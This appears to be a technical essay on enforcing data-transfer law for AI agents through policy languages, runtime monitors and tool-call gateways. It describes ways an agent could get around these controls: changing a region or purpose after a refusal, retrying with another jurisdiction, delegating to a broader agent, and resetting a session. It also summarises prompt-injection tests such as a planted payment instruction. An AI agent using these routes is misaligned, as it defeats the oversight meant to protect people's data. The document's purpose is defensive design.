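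A counter works in this example because the exchange receives only what the agent sends. The rule defines access to include the ability to read data. If the exchange had its own login to a database of 400,000 users, it would probably have access to all of them from the first day, even if it opened only a few records. A quota at the gateway might not change that, because the rule disregards the required security measures when determining access. The total should therefore include all the data a recipient's account can access.

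### What a runtime monitor can enforce

A decision point with a ledger is a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches another program's steps and blocks the next one if it would break a policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. It sees only what has happened so far, so a policy has to meet three conditions:

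1. The policy can be judged from one run of the program, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation occurs at some definite step.

Computer scientists call such policies *safety properties*. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a certain file. The monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read the file.

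The limit of 100,000 people also qualifies, because the 25th result breaks it at a definite step and nothing later can undo the exchange's access to the data. The monitor has to store more than in Schneider's example, but the principle is the same. Some research systems for agents apply it to whole sequences of tool calls.

A duty to delete the data eventually does not qualify, because there is no step at which the monitor could detect a breach. However long the exchange has kept the file, it could still delete it later.

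A deadline fixes the moment of violation, but a monitor cannot guarantee that someone will meet it. Under the Department of Justice's compliance guide, *Data Security Program* (2025), a US company that rejects a prohibited data-brokerage deal must report it within 14 days, even if software rejected it automatically. The gateway's refusal of query 25 would probably start this period. The monitor can stop the agent on the 14th day, but doing so does not file the report.

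The company can turn part of such a duty into a condition on later requests. For example, the policy could deny all further deliveries to the exchange while a report is overdue. A monitor can enforce this rule because it depends only on past events. The rule gives the company a reason to file the report, but little incentive if nobody wants another delivery.

Schneider's monitor can only stop a program. In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor that can also insert and suppress actions can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. A gateway of this type could submit the report itself. It could also delete the company's copy of the results, but not the copy in Shanghai.

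### Obligations and usage control

XACML obligations can handle part of this. A Permit could oblige the enforcement point to add the people to the ledger, but the update would come after the decision, so the two parallel agents could still both be permitted before the ledger changed. XACML is even less able to enforce an obligation to delete the data in 30 days, since it does not track a record after its release.

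*Usage control* extends access control to the period in which someone uses the data. The best-known version, Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's *The UCON_ABC Usage Control Model* (2004), makes attributes *mutable*, so a policy can change the running total when it grants access. It also makes decisions *continuous*, so the system can withdraw access during use. If the agent streams one long result to the exchange, a UCON policy can cut it off when the total approaches 100,000, whereas an ordinary XACML decision is finished before the stream begins.

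The model includes the counter in the policy, but the software must still reserve places correctly when agents work in parallel. The model's obligations are actions that someone must perform before or during use, such as accepting a licence or keeping a window open. The original model does not cover duties due after use ends, but later versions do.

Alexander Pretschner, Manuel Hilty and David Basin addressed those later duties in *Distributed Usage Control* (2006). They proposed replacing the duty with something the data's owner can observe when the owner cannot control the recipient's computer. The weather app's contract could require the exchange to send proof of deletion within 30 days, and the policy could refuse further deliveries if none arrived. The proof might be false, and only an audit of the exchange's systems could reveal that.

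## Systems that translate legal text into policy

In the examples so far, a person reads the law and writes each condition by hand. This is slow, and a new law or court ruling means doing some of it again. Several research systems automate part of this work. How well we can judge their accuracy depends on whether anyone has compared the finished policy with the law itself, or only with an earlier translation of it.

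### CBCMS and its policy language

*CBCMS* (Zhuang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for transfers under the GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). The system first turns legal text into structured entries, then predicts which measures a given transfer requires.

The entries use a format called Policy Definition Language, in which each entry has a condition and an action. The condition gives the responsible party (controller or processor), the jurisdiction (source, target or both), the category of data and the law. The action is a checklist of measures, each marked "required" or "no", under four headings: security, individuals' rights, compliance requirements and supervision.

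To fill in an entry, language-processing software splits the text into words, reduces them to their base forms and discards common ones. It then picks out terms such as "controller" and "encryption" and identifies how they relate. Some meaning is lost in Zhuang and colleagues' own example, although they write that the process loses none. Article 32(1) of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and lists encryption and pseudonymisation among the measures to use "as appropriate". The finished entry requires both without that qualification. This makes the policy too strict, but dropping a similar phrase from a permission could make a policy too broad.

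### Four inputs and a random forest

For the second stage, the researchers collected cases from regulators' reports, official guidelines and a casebook of privacy enforcement. They annotated 4,923 entries by hand: 1,928 for the GDPR, 1,598 for the CCPA and 1,397 for the PIPL. Each entry has four inputs (the data category, its sensitivity, and the source and target jurisdictions), and its annotation is a row of ones and zeros that shows which measures apply.

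They trained a random forest on 70% of the entries and tested it on the other 30%. The forest consists of 100 decision trees that vote on each measure. They compared it with a baseline of fixed rules, which makes one list of measures based on the data's sensitivity and another based on the jurisdiction's role as source or target, then keeps only the measures on both lists.

The F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted measures that the annotators had also marked) with recall (the share of marked measures that the model predicted). The figures below are averages that weight every measure equally.

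| Law | Measures | Random forest F1 | Baseline F1 | Average time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 24 | 96.29% | 76.56% | 11.01 ms |
| CCPA | 12 | 95.04% | 69.88% | 6.49 ms |
| PIPL | 15 | 97.32% | 75.65% | 7.64 ms |

With 1,100 requests a second, a prediction still took only about 12 to 13 milliseconds.

### What the scores measure

Some of these measures are almost always required. Encryption under the PIPL applies in 412 of about 420 test entries. The forest's recall for it is 100% and its precision is 98.10%, so it predicted encryption about 420 times, or for every entry. A rule that always required encryption would get the same F1 of 99.04%, while the researchers' baseline scored 63.83%. Four other measures show the same pattern. Much of the forest's lead on these measures therefore comes from a weak baseline.

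The random split may also make the test too easy. If there were 30 data categories, four levels of sensitivity and six pairs of jurisdictions, only 720 combinations would be possible, so most test entries would have an exact match in the training data. The forest could score well by memorizing the usual annotation for each combination. Holding out whole categories of data would make the test harder, and a lookup table of the most common annotation for each combination would be a fairer baseline.

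A high score also requires the annotations to depend on little besides the four inputs, but transfer law depends on much more. Suppose the Dutch retailer is choosing between two model providers in California, and only one is certified under the Data Privacy Framework. The four inputs are the same for both, so the forest has to give the same answer. The forest also predicts whether China requires a security assessment, with an F1 of 97.14%. For ordinary personal data, that requirement usually depends on how many people's data the company has exported since January, which is not one of the inputs.

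Even a correct prediction would not determine whether a gateway should allow a request, because the output is a list of duties. The GDPR list includes an adequacy decision, appropriate safeguards and exemptions as three separate measures, although an exporter needs only one of them. A policy author could attach some measures to a Permit as XACML obligations. An enforcement point can encrypt a file, but it can't appoint a data protection officer or carry out the PIPL measure called "punishment for illegal acts".

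The prediction time excludes the slowest step, in which the data's owner and user both confirm the resulting policy with digital signatures. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would spend most of its time waiting if people had to sign, but if the agent signs for its user, the step no longer provides a human check.

Zhuang and colleagues designed the system to prevent accidental violations by people who don't know the law, and explicitly exclude deliberate violations. The party requesting the data also states the source and target jurisdictions, so an agent could get around the system by retrying with a different target jurisdiction.

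### Rules extracted by hand from European law

In earlier projects, people did the translation themselves, so these projects show more clearly where it becomes difficult. In *Extracting Access Control and Conflict Resolution Policies from European Data Protection Law*, Fatema, Chadwick and Van Alsenoy (2012) wrote 21 English rules based on the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, merged them into 15 and converted those into XACML. A separate decision point evaluates the legal rules, and its decisions take priority over the policies of the data's issuer, the person concerned and the controller.

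Their main transfer rule looks like this in simplified form:

```
if the destination lacks adequate protection
   and (the person consented to a transfer to this requester
        or (purpose = "performance of a contract"
            and the contract has the right parties)
        or the requester holds a transfer mandate):
    Permit
otherwise, if the destination is not on the allowed list:
    Deny
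```

The Directive allowed the second exception only if the transfer was *necessary* for the contract. The rule checks the purpose that the requester gives and a signed contract that names the parties and the type of data. An agent could fill in "performance of a contract" whether or not the contract requires the transfer. The mandate is safer because a trusted authority issues it as a credential only after the requester goes through a legal procedure, so the software only has to verify the credential.

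In *A Semi-Automated Methodology for Extracting access control rules*, Fatema, Debruyne and colleagues (2016) counted how much of the Directive this approach could cover. Of 53 provisions that mention an action on personal data, 27 could contribute to enforceable rules. Another 14 were general guidelines, such as the duty to process data fairly, and the system's design already handled three more. The other nine depended too much on other laws or on human judgment, such as deciding whether a company's legitimate interest outweighs a person's rights.

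The same researchers created a restricted form of English that software converts into XACML. More than 100 test requests produced the expected decisions. The researchers built these tests from the rules they had already written, so the results support the conversion into XACML but not the earlier translation of the Directive into restricted English.

### Descriptions of processing checked against the GDPR

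SPECIAL, an EU-funded research project, compared descriptions of a company's data processing with an encoded version of the GDPR. *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking* (Bonatti, Kirrane and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. For each process, a company lists the data, purpose, operation, recipients, storage and legal basis, as well as the duties it fulfils. The software treats this description as a set of possible operations and checks whether the encoded law allows every operation in the set.

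In one example, a company collects data about people's religion on the basis of ordinary consent under Article 6. The check fails because religion is sensitive data and needs a basis from Article 9. If the company collects location data instead, the check passes. The software detects a real inconsistency, but a human expert has to choose the legal basis, and the software does not verify the company's claim that it fulfils its duties. The encoding includes Chapter V, but Bonatti and colleagues consider a complete encoding of the GDPR impossible because so many of its terms are subjective.

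The software can also compare a description with the consent a person has given. In tests, each comparison took 150 to 190 microseconds, partly because the software preprocesses the descriptions. A company can describe in advance what a payroll program will do with data, because the program does the same thing every month. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the company would need either a new description for each tool call or one broad enough to cover anything the agent might do. A broad description will often fail because the check requires every operation in it to be allowed.

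National law adds further gaps. *Model Driven Engineering for Data Protection and Privacy* (Torre, Alferez and colleagues, 2020) encodes 35 GDPR rules and identifies 20 points where the answer depends on a member state's law. One is Article 49, which lets member states limit transfers of particular categories of data for important reasons of public interest. The model has an empty function here, which an analyst has to complete for each country.

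Torre and colleagues also found that lawyers had trouble checking the result. The legal experts on the project learned to read its diagrams fairly easily but found the formal rules intimidating. Plain-English explanations helped but weren't enough, because one article could be spread over several rules, and the experts could no longer relate those rules to the article. The researchers then added tables that linked each rule to its article.

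### The US health-privacy rule

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets conditions on who may send personal data to whom, though it is not a transfer law. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) translates seven sections of the rule into formal logic, along with two sections of a financial-privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The paper omits the remaining sections of both laws because they do not state operational requirements.

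Much of what they did translate depends on subjective concepts. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) represents each such concept as an *uninterpreted predicate*, a named condition that the logic does not define. Its algorithm checks everything it can against a log of past actions and returns the unresolved conditions as a *residual policy*.

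Suppose a hospital may send a record to the police if a doctor believes in good faith that this will prevent serious harm. The log shows that the recipient was a police force, so the algorithm settles that condition. The residual policy then asks only whether the doctor held that belief in good faith, which a person has to decide. Conditions about the future also stay in the residual policy. For example, if a patient has requested a copy of a record and the hospital has 30 days to respond, the algorithm checks that condition again after more events have been logged.

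This is more informative than XACML's Indeterminate result, which can list missing attributes but doesn't return the part of the policy that remains to be decided. With the retailer's transfer formula, the software could check the country, the company and the contract, leaving the privacy team to decide only whether the query was limited to necessary data. However, the algorithm checks a log, so the hospital may already have sent the record. To prevent an unlawful transfer, a gateway would have to hold the request until someone answers the remaining question.

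The projects count different things, so their results do not give a single percentage of the law that software can decide.

| Work | Law | Decided by software | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatema and colleagues | 1995 Directive | Rules based on 27 of 53 provisions | Nine provisions that need judgment or other laws; fulfilment of 14 guidelines |
| Bonatti and colleagues | GDPR | Whether a description fits the encoded articles | Legal basis; whether the company fulfils its duties |
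| Torre and colleagues | GDPR | 35 rules, once completed for a country | 20 points of national law |
| Garg and colleagues | HIPAA | Conditions that the log can settle | Subjective conditions |
| Zhuang and colleagues | GDPR, CCPA, PIPL | Which of 51 measures to predict | Whether the measures are in place and the transfer may go ahead |

### Language models as policy writers

Language models make the translation much less work, but their mistakes can be easy to overlook. *LMN* (Sonune, Rai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to turn English instructions into attribute-based rules. In the paper's own example, the text gives non-faculty staff access to the payroll system and denies some student assistants access to another system at weekends. The output omits the payroll rule and instead has a rule that *allows* the assistants' weekend access, directly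 above the correct rule that denies it. The wrong rule would have no effect under deny-overrides, but under first-applicable it would give the assistants that access.

Sonune and colleagues evaluated the tool's output mainly by its similarity to a reference text. Such scores are poorly suited to access rules, because changing "Deny" to "Allow" replaces only one word but reverses the decision.

Two systems from 2026 write policies in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, and check them with Cedar's analysis tools. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) give a model a policy document and an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. The model drafts Cedar rules, and Cedar's tools check the draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model then judges whether the draft matches the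 source text.

Mondl and colleagues tested this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of those rules. In recordings of ordinary tasks, the new policies blocked 94 to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the set of tools. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate which patient the record belonged to and to obtain confirmation before writing. Because the runs were recorded, the agent could not respond to a block, though a live agent could perhaps have complied and continued. Mondl and colleagues did not measure whether agents could still do their work under the policies.

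### AutoCedar

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, settle what the policy should do before a model writes it. The system works in this order:

1. A model proposes a schema, which lists the types of user, data and action and their attributes.
2. It maps each sentence of the requirements to the requests it affects, and writes each condition as a short piece of Cedar.
3. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
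4. The software combines the approved pieces into *floors*, which are requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what it may allow.
5. A model writes the policy, and a verifier compares it with the floors and ceilings. If a check fails, the model learns whether to loosen or tighten the policy, usually with an example of a request that it gets wrong.

For each type of request, the verifier has to prove that

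$$L \subseteq P \subseteq U$$

where *P* is the set of requests the policy permits, *L* the set that the floors require and *U* the set that the ceilings allow. If the requirements list every permitted case, *L* and *U* are the same and the policy has to match them exactly.

Suppose the retailer's requirements let analysts at the Indian subsidiary read customer records, except health records, while the contract clauses are in force, and forbid everything else. If the model omits the exception, the verifier returns a request that the policy wrongly allows, such as one for a health record by an analyst while the clauses are in force, with an instruction to tighten the policy. The verifier covers every request that the schema can express, whereas ordinary testing would find this mistake only if someone had thought to test such a request.

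Vatsa and colleagues tested the last step on 221 tasks that came with a schema and a finished set of floors and ceilings, and the system produced a passing policy for all of them. They tested the translation from English on 200 other cases, each with a separately built reference policy. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. A model had written the English in these cases from structured specifications, so the text was more explicit than most real requirements, and probably much more explicit than transfer law.

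### What the verifier can prove

Three of the 200 runs did not finish, and 19 finished with a policy that differed from the reference. All 19 had passed verification. The errors were in the floors and ceilings, and in 17 cases the floors required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied. If this happened with a transfer policy, the company would be sending data unlawfully despite having a proof that its policy was correct.

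The verifier proves only that the policy fits its specification, so it cannot detect a specification that misstates the law. If the retailer's reviewer accepts "clauses in force" as a full statement of Article 46, the verifier will approve a policy that does not require a transfer impact assessment. An incomplete schema can also hide a mistake. If it records the user's country but not their employer, the policy cannot distinguish George, who reads his own company's database while travelling, from someone at a foreign support firm.

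The result therefore depends on the reviewer in the third step. AutoCedar shows each condition in plain English beside its source sentence, which should be easier for a lawyer to check than a complete policy. In one study, 14 participants preferred AutoCedar's policies in 82 of 98 answers, but they compared finished policies and did not act as reviewers. The legal experts who worked with Torre and colleagues had trouble even with plain-English explanations, so a trial with privacy lawyers would be worthwhile.

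The links between sentences and rules also help when the law changes. If a reviewer corrects one condition, AutoCedar sends only the affected parts back for approval and then verifies the new policy as a whole. For now, AutoCedar can resume work only on the document it started with, so someone has to enter a change in the law as a correction to the old text.

A company can partly test the specification against the law by asking lawyers to decide a set of cases before they see the policy. The EDPB's examples of what is and isn't a transfer would be a good start.

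## Gateways that check an agent's tool calls

For agents, the policy enforcement point is usually a gateway. Researchers have built experimental gateways, and Amazon sells one. These gateways can reliably enforce a transfer rule when a tool's name and arguments determine which data it returns, but many agents have a general query tool whose name and arguments reveal much less about that data.

### A proxy that hides tools from the model

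*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tests a proxy for the Model Context Protocol. Each tool in its registry has a tag for a business domain, such as payments, analytics or identity. An agent presents a signed token containing its role, and a policy file lists the tags that each role may use. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only those with a permitted tag. It checks the tag again when the agent calls a tool, because the model might invent a tool's name or pick one up from text that an attacker planted in a document.

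The registry held 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent to use a tool from a forbidden domain. Some contain an explicit request for the forbidden action, while others contain an implied request, a claim of special authority or a harmless first step. The models had between 71 and 182 tools available for each task, except when the proxy had removed the forbidden ones. The table shows how often the models chose a forbidden tool.

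| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Behind the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros are guaranteed by the design because a model can't choose a tool that is missing from its list. The abstract describes the choices in the first column as made "even when explicitly instructed not to", but only the models given the written allowlist had that instruction.

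The allowlist named the permitted tools and forbade all others. It worked well for Llama and badly for Qwen, a model of about the same size. Qwen's rate even rose from 52% to 58% on requests that only implied the forbidden action. A company could not have predicted this from the models' general ability, so it would have to test each model it uses.

These rates probably overstate the problem for current agents. All three models are small or mid-range, and Uppala forced them to call a tool, so they could not refuse. A second test, which let them decline, had 140 ordinary requests that the agent was allowed to carry out and 100 that it could not satisfy with its permitted tools.

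| Model | Ordinary tasks done: no guidance | Allowlist | Proxy | No tool called for impossible requests: allowlist | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 13% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% | 35% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 99% | 99% |

With only the written allowlist, Haiku called no tool for 99 of the 100 impossible requests. This suggests that the forced choice explains much of its 11.5%. But Haiku also completed fewer than a fifth of the ordinary tasks, so it may just have tended not to call tools, whatever the request.

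The proxy refused none of the authorised calls. It shortened the list of tools the models chose from, which raised Llama's success rate and lowered Qwen's. With the proxy in place, Llama still called some tool for 71 of the 100 impossible requests. Such a call can disclose data without helping the user.

Listing the tools through the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while a model usually needs half a second or more to respond. The proxy relies on a trustworthy token issuer and registry. It also doesn't cover delegation, so the Indian analyst's agent could ask an agent with broader permissions at the Dutch headquarters to read the records for it.

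### How Amazon's gateway turns a call into a Cedar request

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a similar control in Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The control left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Companies can write the policies in Cedar, the language AutoCedar's models used.

AWS's *Policy Overview* explains how the gateway combines a user's signed token with a tool call to form a request that Cedar can evaluate. In the retailer's case, the request might look like this:

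| Part of the request | Where the gateway gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | User ID in the token | analyst-17 |
| Tags on the principal | Other claims in the token | employer: IndianSubsidiary |
| Action | Name of the tool | query_customers |
| Resource | The gateway itself | The retailer's gateway |
| Context | Arguments of the call | region: "EU"; the query |

Each policy either permits or forbids requests that meet its conditions. Under the rules in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, one matching forbid policy is enough to deny a request. If no forbid policy matches, the request is allowed only if at least one permit policy matches. This resembles XACML's deny-overrides with a deny-biased enforcement point. AgentCore also has a LOG_ONLY mode for testing, which records decisions without enforcing them, so if a company forgets to change the setting, calls that the policies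 deny will still go through.

The format has no obvious place for the data's location. In XACML, the resource would be the customer record, with its country and category as attributes. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource in AgentCore must be the gateway, and policy authors can't define new entity types. The location therefore has to come from the call's arguments or the user's token. Cedar's *Best practice* guidance is to keep facts about the resource out of the context, but the retailer has little choice under AgentCore's schema.

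What a policy can check also depends on how the caller signs in. A user who signs in with an OAuth token can have tags, such as an employer. A caller that uses AWS's own identity system has only an identifier, so a policy can check little more than its account or role name. If the agent signs in with a service account in that system, the policy has no information about the analyst.

### A transfer rule and a missing region

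Suppose the retailer has also started selling in India and keeps those customers' records in Mumbai. One tool, query_customers, searches both databases. It takes an optional region, "EU" or "IN", and searches both if the call omits it. A first policy permits the subsidiary's analysts to use the tool. A second forbids access to European records without a transfer ground, which the retailer's identity service adds to the token after checking the contract register. In Cedar, with some names shortened:

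```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"query_customers", resource)
when {
  context.input.region == "EU" &&
  !(principal.hasTag("transfer_ground") &&
    principal.getTag("transfer_ground") == "SCC")
};
```

"SCC" stands for standard contractual clauses. If an analyst has no transfer ground and the agent omits the region, Cedar evaluates the request as follows:

1. The permit policy matches, because the analyst works for the subsidiary.
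2. The forbid policy tries to read the region, finds none and returns an error.
3. Cedar leaves a policy that returns an error out of the decision.
4. One permit policy matches and no forbid policy does, so the answer is Allow.

The tool then searches both databases and returns European records. Under XACML's deny-overrides algorithm, with MustBePresent set to true, the same error would have made the result Indeterminate. Skipping a faulty permit policy is safe because it can only remove a permission, but skipping a faulty forbid policy removes a prohibition. Cedar's source code has no way of handling errors other than skipping the policy, although a comment mentions that the developers debated alternatives.

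Schema validation is meant to catch this mistake before the policy goes live. AWS generates a schema from the gateway's list of tools, with the name and type of every argument, and policies must validate against it. The validator can detect a misspelled tool name or a number compared with text. It also rejects a policy that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. A Cedar sample project mirrored on Rust Digger, a website about Rust software, contains this error in a forbid policy, and the validator flags it.

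The obvious correction satisfies the validator and still fails open. The author could begin the condition with `context.input has region &&`. If the region is missing, that test is false, the forbid policy does not match and the answer is still Allow. The author needs to turn the rule around:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"query_customers", resource)
unless {
  (context.input has region && context.input.region == "IN") ||
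  (principal.hasTag("transfer_ground") &&
   principal.getTag("transfer_ground") == "SCC")
};
```

Here are the results for an analyst who has no transfer ground:

| Region in the call | First version | With a presence test added | With `unless` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "IN" | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| "EU" | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| "eu" | **Allow** | **Allow** | Deny |
| Missing | **Allow** | **Allow** | Deny |

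The third row matters if the tool ignores capitalisation, because Cedar doesn't. The `unless` version denies every value that its author did not foresee.

Outside AgentCore, validation is optional, and Cedar will evaluate policies that fail it. One Cloud Please, a cloud-computing blog, suggests that developers consider overriding an Allow when the response lists any errors. This would have caught the first version but not the second, which produces no error. AgentCore has a setting for how strictly it treats validation findings. One of AWS's testing examples sets it to ignore all findings, which a company should not do for a transfer policy.

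The transfer ground can become outdated too. If the contract ends at noon, a token issued at nine still carries "SCC" until it expires, so the retailer should issue tokens that last minutes rather than hours. Each tag covers only one recipient, so the company that runs the model needs a separate tag.

### One query tool for every region

Suppose the query_customers tool accepts a database query as free text. Uppala's proxy would give the tool a tag such as "customers", and an agent with that tag could read everything the tool can reach. AgentCore can also inspect the text of the query, but Cedar can match text only with a wildcard, not regular expressions. A rule that blocks queries containing "address" would allow `SELECT * FROM customers`, which returns every column without naming any. It would also block a harmless count of customers whose address is incomplete.

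The region argument is reliable only if it controls what the query can reach. If the tool uses the argument to choose between two database connections, a model that writes "IN" gets Indian records whatever the query contains. If the tool runs every query on a shared database and only logs the region, the model can write "IN" and still read the European table.

A purpose argument does not control the data in this way. Suppose the retailer permits addresses for "delivery" but not for "returns analysis". The model supplies the purpose, so after a refusal it can change the purpose to "delivery", as it might change a region. The log will then record the request as a delivery query, even though it had nothing to do with a delivery.

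The analyst is a better source for the purpose and could choose a type of task before the agent starts. The identity service would put that choice in the signed token, much as it adds a user's department in an example on AWS's security blog. The agent can't change the purpose, but one purpose covers the whole task. An investigation of returns might take 50 queries, and a single purpose can't show whether each query needs all the columns it selects.

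A gateway can also require evidence along with the stated purpose. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a gateway whose requests have separate fields for purpose, data classification and external transfer. A rule can require a particular type of evidence, such as an approved risk assessment, and the gateway refers the request to a person if it is missing. They tested several systems on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people labelled the cases independently and agreed on all of them. The fixed-rule systems were more cautious than these annotators, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched their answers more closely. A company that relies on fixed rules for open-ended requests should therefore expect to review many that a person would have allowed.

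### Narrow tools and labelled records

The retailer could replace the general tool with narrow ones, such as a returns_by_reason tool that takes a region and a month and returns only counts. The tool's name and arguments would then determine what it discloses, and Cedar can check both. The analyst could find out why returns went up without any customer's name leaving Frankfurt.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) applies a similar idea to the policies themselves. Each policy lists the fields that a call must contain, with their types, and the system denies any call that no policy covers. Uchibeke works for APort, which develops the system. In a public contest, attackers who tried to persuade an agent to take forbidden actions succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The median decision took 53 milliseconds. The system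 evaluates actions but not their content, so it would not detect a customer's address in a permitted message.

Narrow tools work only for questions that somebody foresaw. If the analyst asks whether the same customers keep returning shoes, returns_by_reason is no help, and a developer has to build another tool. Companies give agents general query tools to avoid this work.

If records are labelled, a system can allow free-text queries but limit the results. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes an AWS design that does this in three steps. A program called an interceptor first replaces the user's token with one limited to that user's part of the organisation. The gateway then checks the call against its Cedar policies, and the data store applies its own rules to each row and column. If the retailer labelled each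 row with the customer's country, `SELECT * FROM customers` would return only the rows the analyst may see.

When the data store enforces the transfer rules, it applies them using labels for where each record belongs, so the model can't evade them by rewording the query. But the store may drop rows without notifying the agent, which could then attribute a rise in returns to a faulty shoe in India when most of the increase was in Europe. The tool's result should include a notice that rows were withheld. The store's rules also depend on the user's token, so they restrict the analyst's access but not the model provider's, unless the token identifies both. Once the records are in the agent's context, they no longer carry their labels.

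### Rules that use the session's history

A gateway can detect some violations only by considering several calls together. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets policies refer to earlier calls as well as to the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments and the addresses it contacts. A small program inside the agent's software reports each call to a central server, which can allow it, deny it or send it to a person. The retailer could write a rule that stops the agent from messaging an outside address after it has read European records.

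Adding AgentGuard takes about ten lines of code, according to Luo and colleagues, but their short paper includes no measurements of how well it works. The agent's own software supplies the identity and session and enforces the server's decision, so a separate gateway is harder to bypass if that software is faulty or compromised.

AWS has a comparable feature called temporal policies, written in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS post republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, justifies the feature on the grounds that a call can be safe by itself but harmful after an earlier one. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a payment only to an account that the agent looked up in the previous hour. The rule compares the payment with the lookup tool's output, so the model can't satisfy it by inventing an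 account number.

The feature has several limits that matter for transfer law, most of them listed in AWS's *Temporal policies*:

- **Sessions:** The caller supplies the session ID, so a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a limit on calls is not a security control against a determined caller.
- **Time:** A rule can look back 24 hours at most, while the American bulk-data rule counts people over 12 months.
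- **Totals:** A policy can add up a field in the calls' arguments, but the number of people in a result is part of the output.
- **Location:** The gateway and all its targets must be in one AWS account and region, which is awkward for a company with data in Frankfurt and Mumbai.

A rule change also ends every active session, and the agent has to start a new one. If the retailer tightens its transfer policy mid-task, the gateway loses its record of what the agent has read, but the agent may still have those customers' details in its context. The retailer should restart the agent along with the session.

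### Attributes inferred by a language model

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a language model to supply attributes that no database contains. For each tool call, the model answers five fixed questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the request clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
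- Do the call's arguments follow from the request?

The model must choose each answer from a short list, such as "aligned" or "misaligned" for the last question. An ordered set of fixed rules then decides whether to allow the call, and denies it if no rule matches.

In the paper's main example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob. While reading her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to send her the money instead. The payment tool fits Alice's goal, but Eve's account does not follow from Alice's request, so the rules deny the call. The agent receives the reason for the denial and can then pay Bob.

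Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit with 7,545 attacks of this kind. With the model Qwen3-235B, 26.5% of the attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against one protected by MetaPermit. The agent also completed more tasks with MetaPermit than with two earlier defences. But the protected agent lost much of its usefulness on open-ended tasks, where instructions found along the way are sometimes legitimate. The table shows the share of these tasks that agents completed under attack.

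| Open-ended tasks | Qwen3-235B, unprotected | With MetaPermit | MiniMax-M2.7, unprotected | With MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45% | 9% | 31% | 17% |
| Daily life | 61% | 15% | 55% | 36% |
| GitHub | 69% | 19% | 54% | 30% |

The decisions also vary for identical inputs. The researchers ran each of 50 requests 20 times. All five answers stayed the same in every run for only 6% of the requests. The final decision stayed the same for 42%, compared with 32% when the model decided directly. The fixed rules reduce this variation, but more than half of the requests were still allowed in some runs and refused in others. An exporter would find it hard to explain to a regulator why its gateway allowed a transfer and later refused an identical one.

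A more basic problem for transfer law is that MetaPermit checks whether a call matches what the user wants, and the user may want something unlawful. If the analyst clearly asks for European customers' addresses, the tool and arguments both fit the request, and the rules could well allow it even without a transfer ground. The inferred attributes would be more useful for judging whether a query selects more data than its task needs. The retailer could let an inferred attribute change an Allow to a Deny or a referral, but never let it supply a legal ground. A wrong inference could then block useful work but could not authorise a transfer.

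The next table compares the controls in three situations. In the first, the agent gives the region as "IN" but queries a European table in a shared database. In the second, it requests addresses, claiming they are for delivery. In the third, it lawfully reads records for a Dutch employee, then posts them in a channel that the Indian subsidiary can see.

| Control | False region | False purpose | Posting after a lawful read |
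|---|---|---|---|
| Tags on tools | Allows | Allows | Allows, if the agent may post |
| Narrow tools | Prevents | Prevents, if none returns addresses | Leaves only counts to post |
| Labels on records | Prevents | Prevents, if the purpose comes from the token | Allows |
| Session history | Allows | Allows | Prevents within the session |
| MetaPermit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

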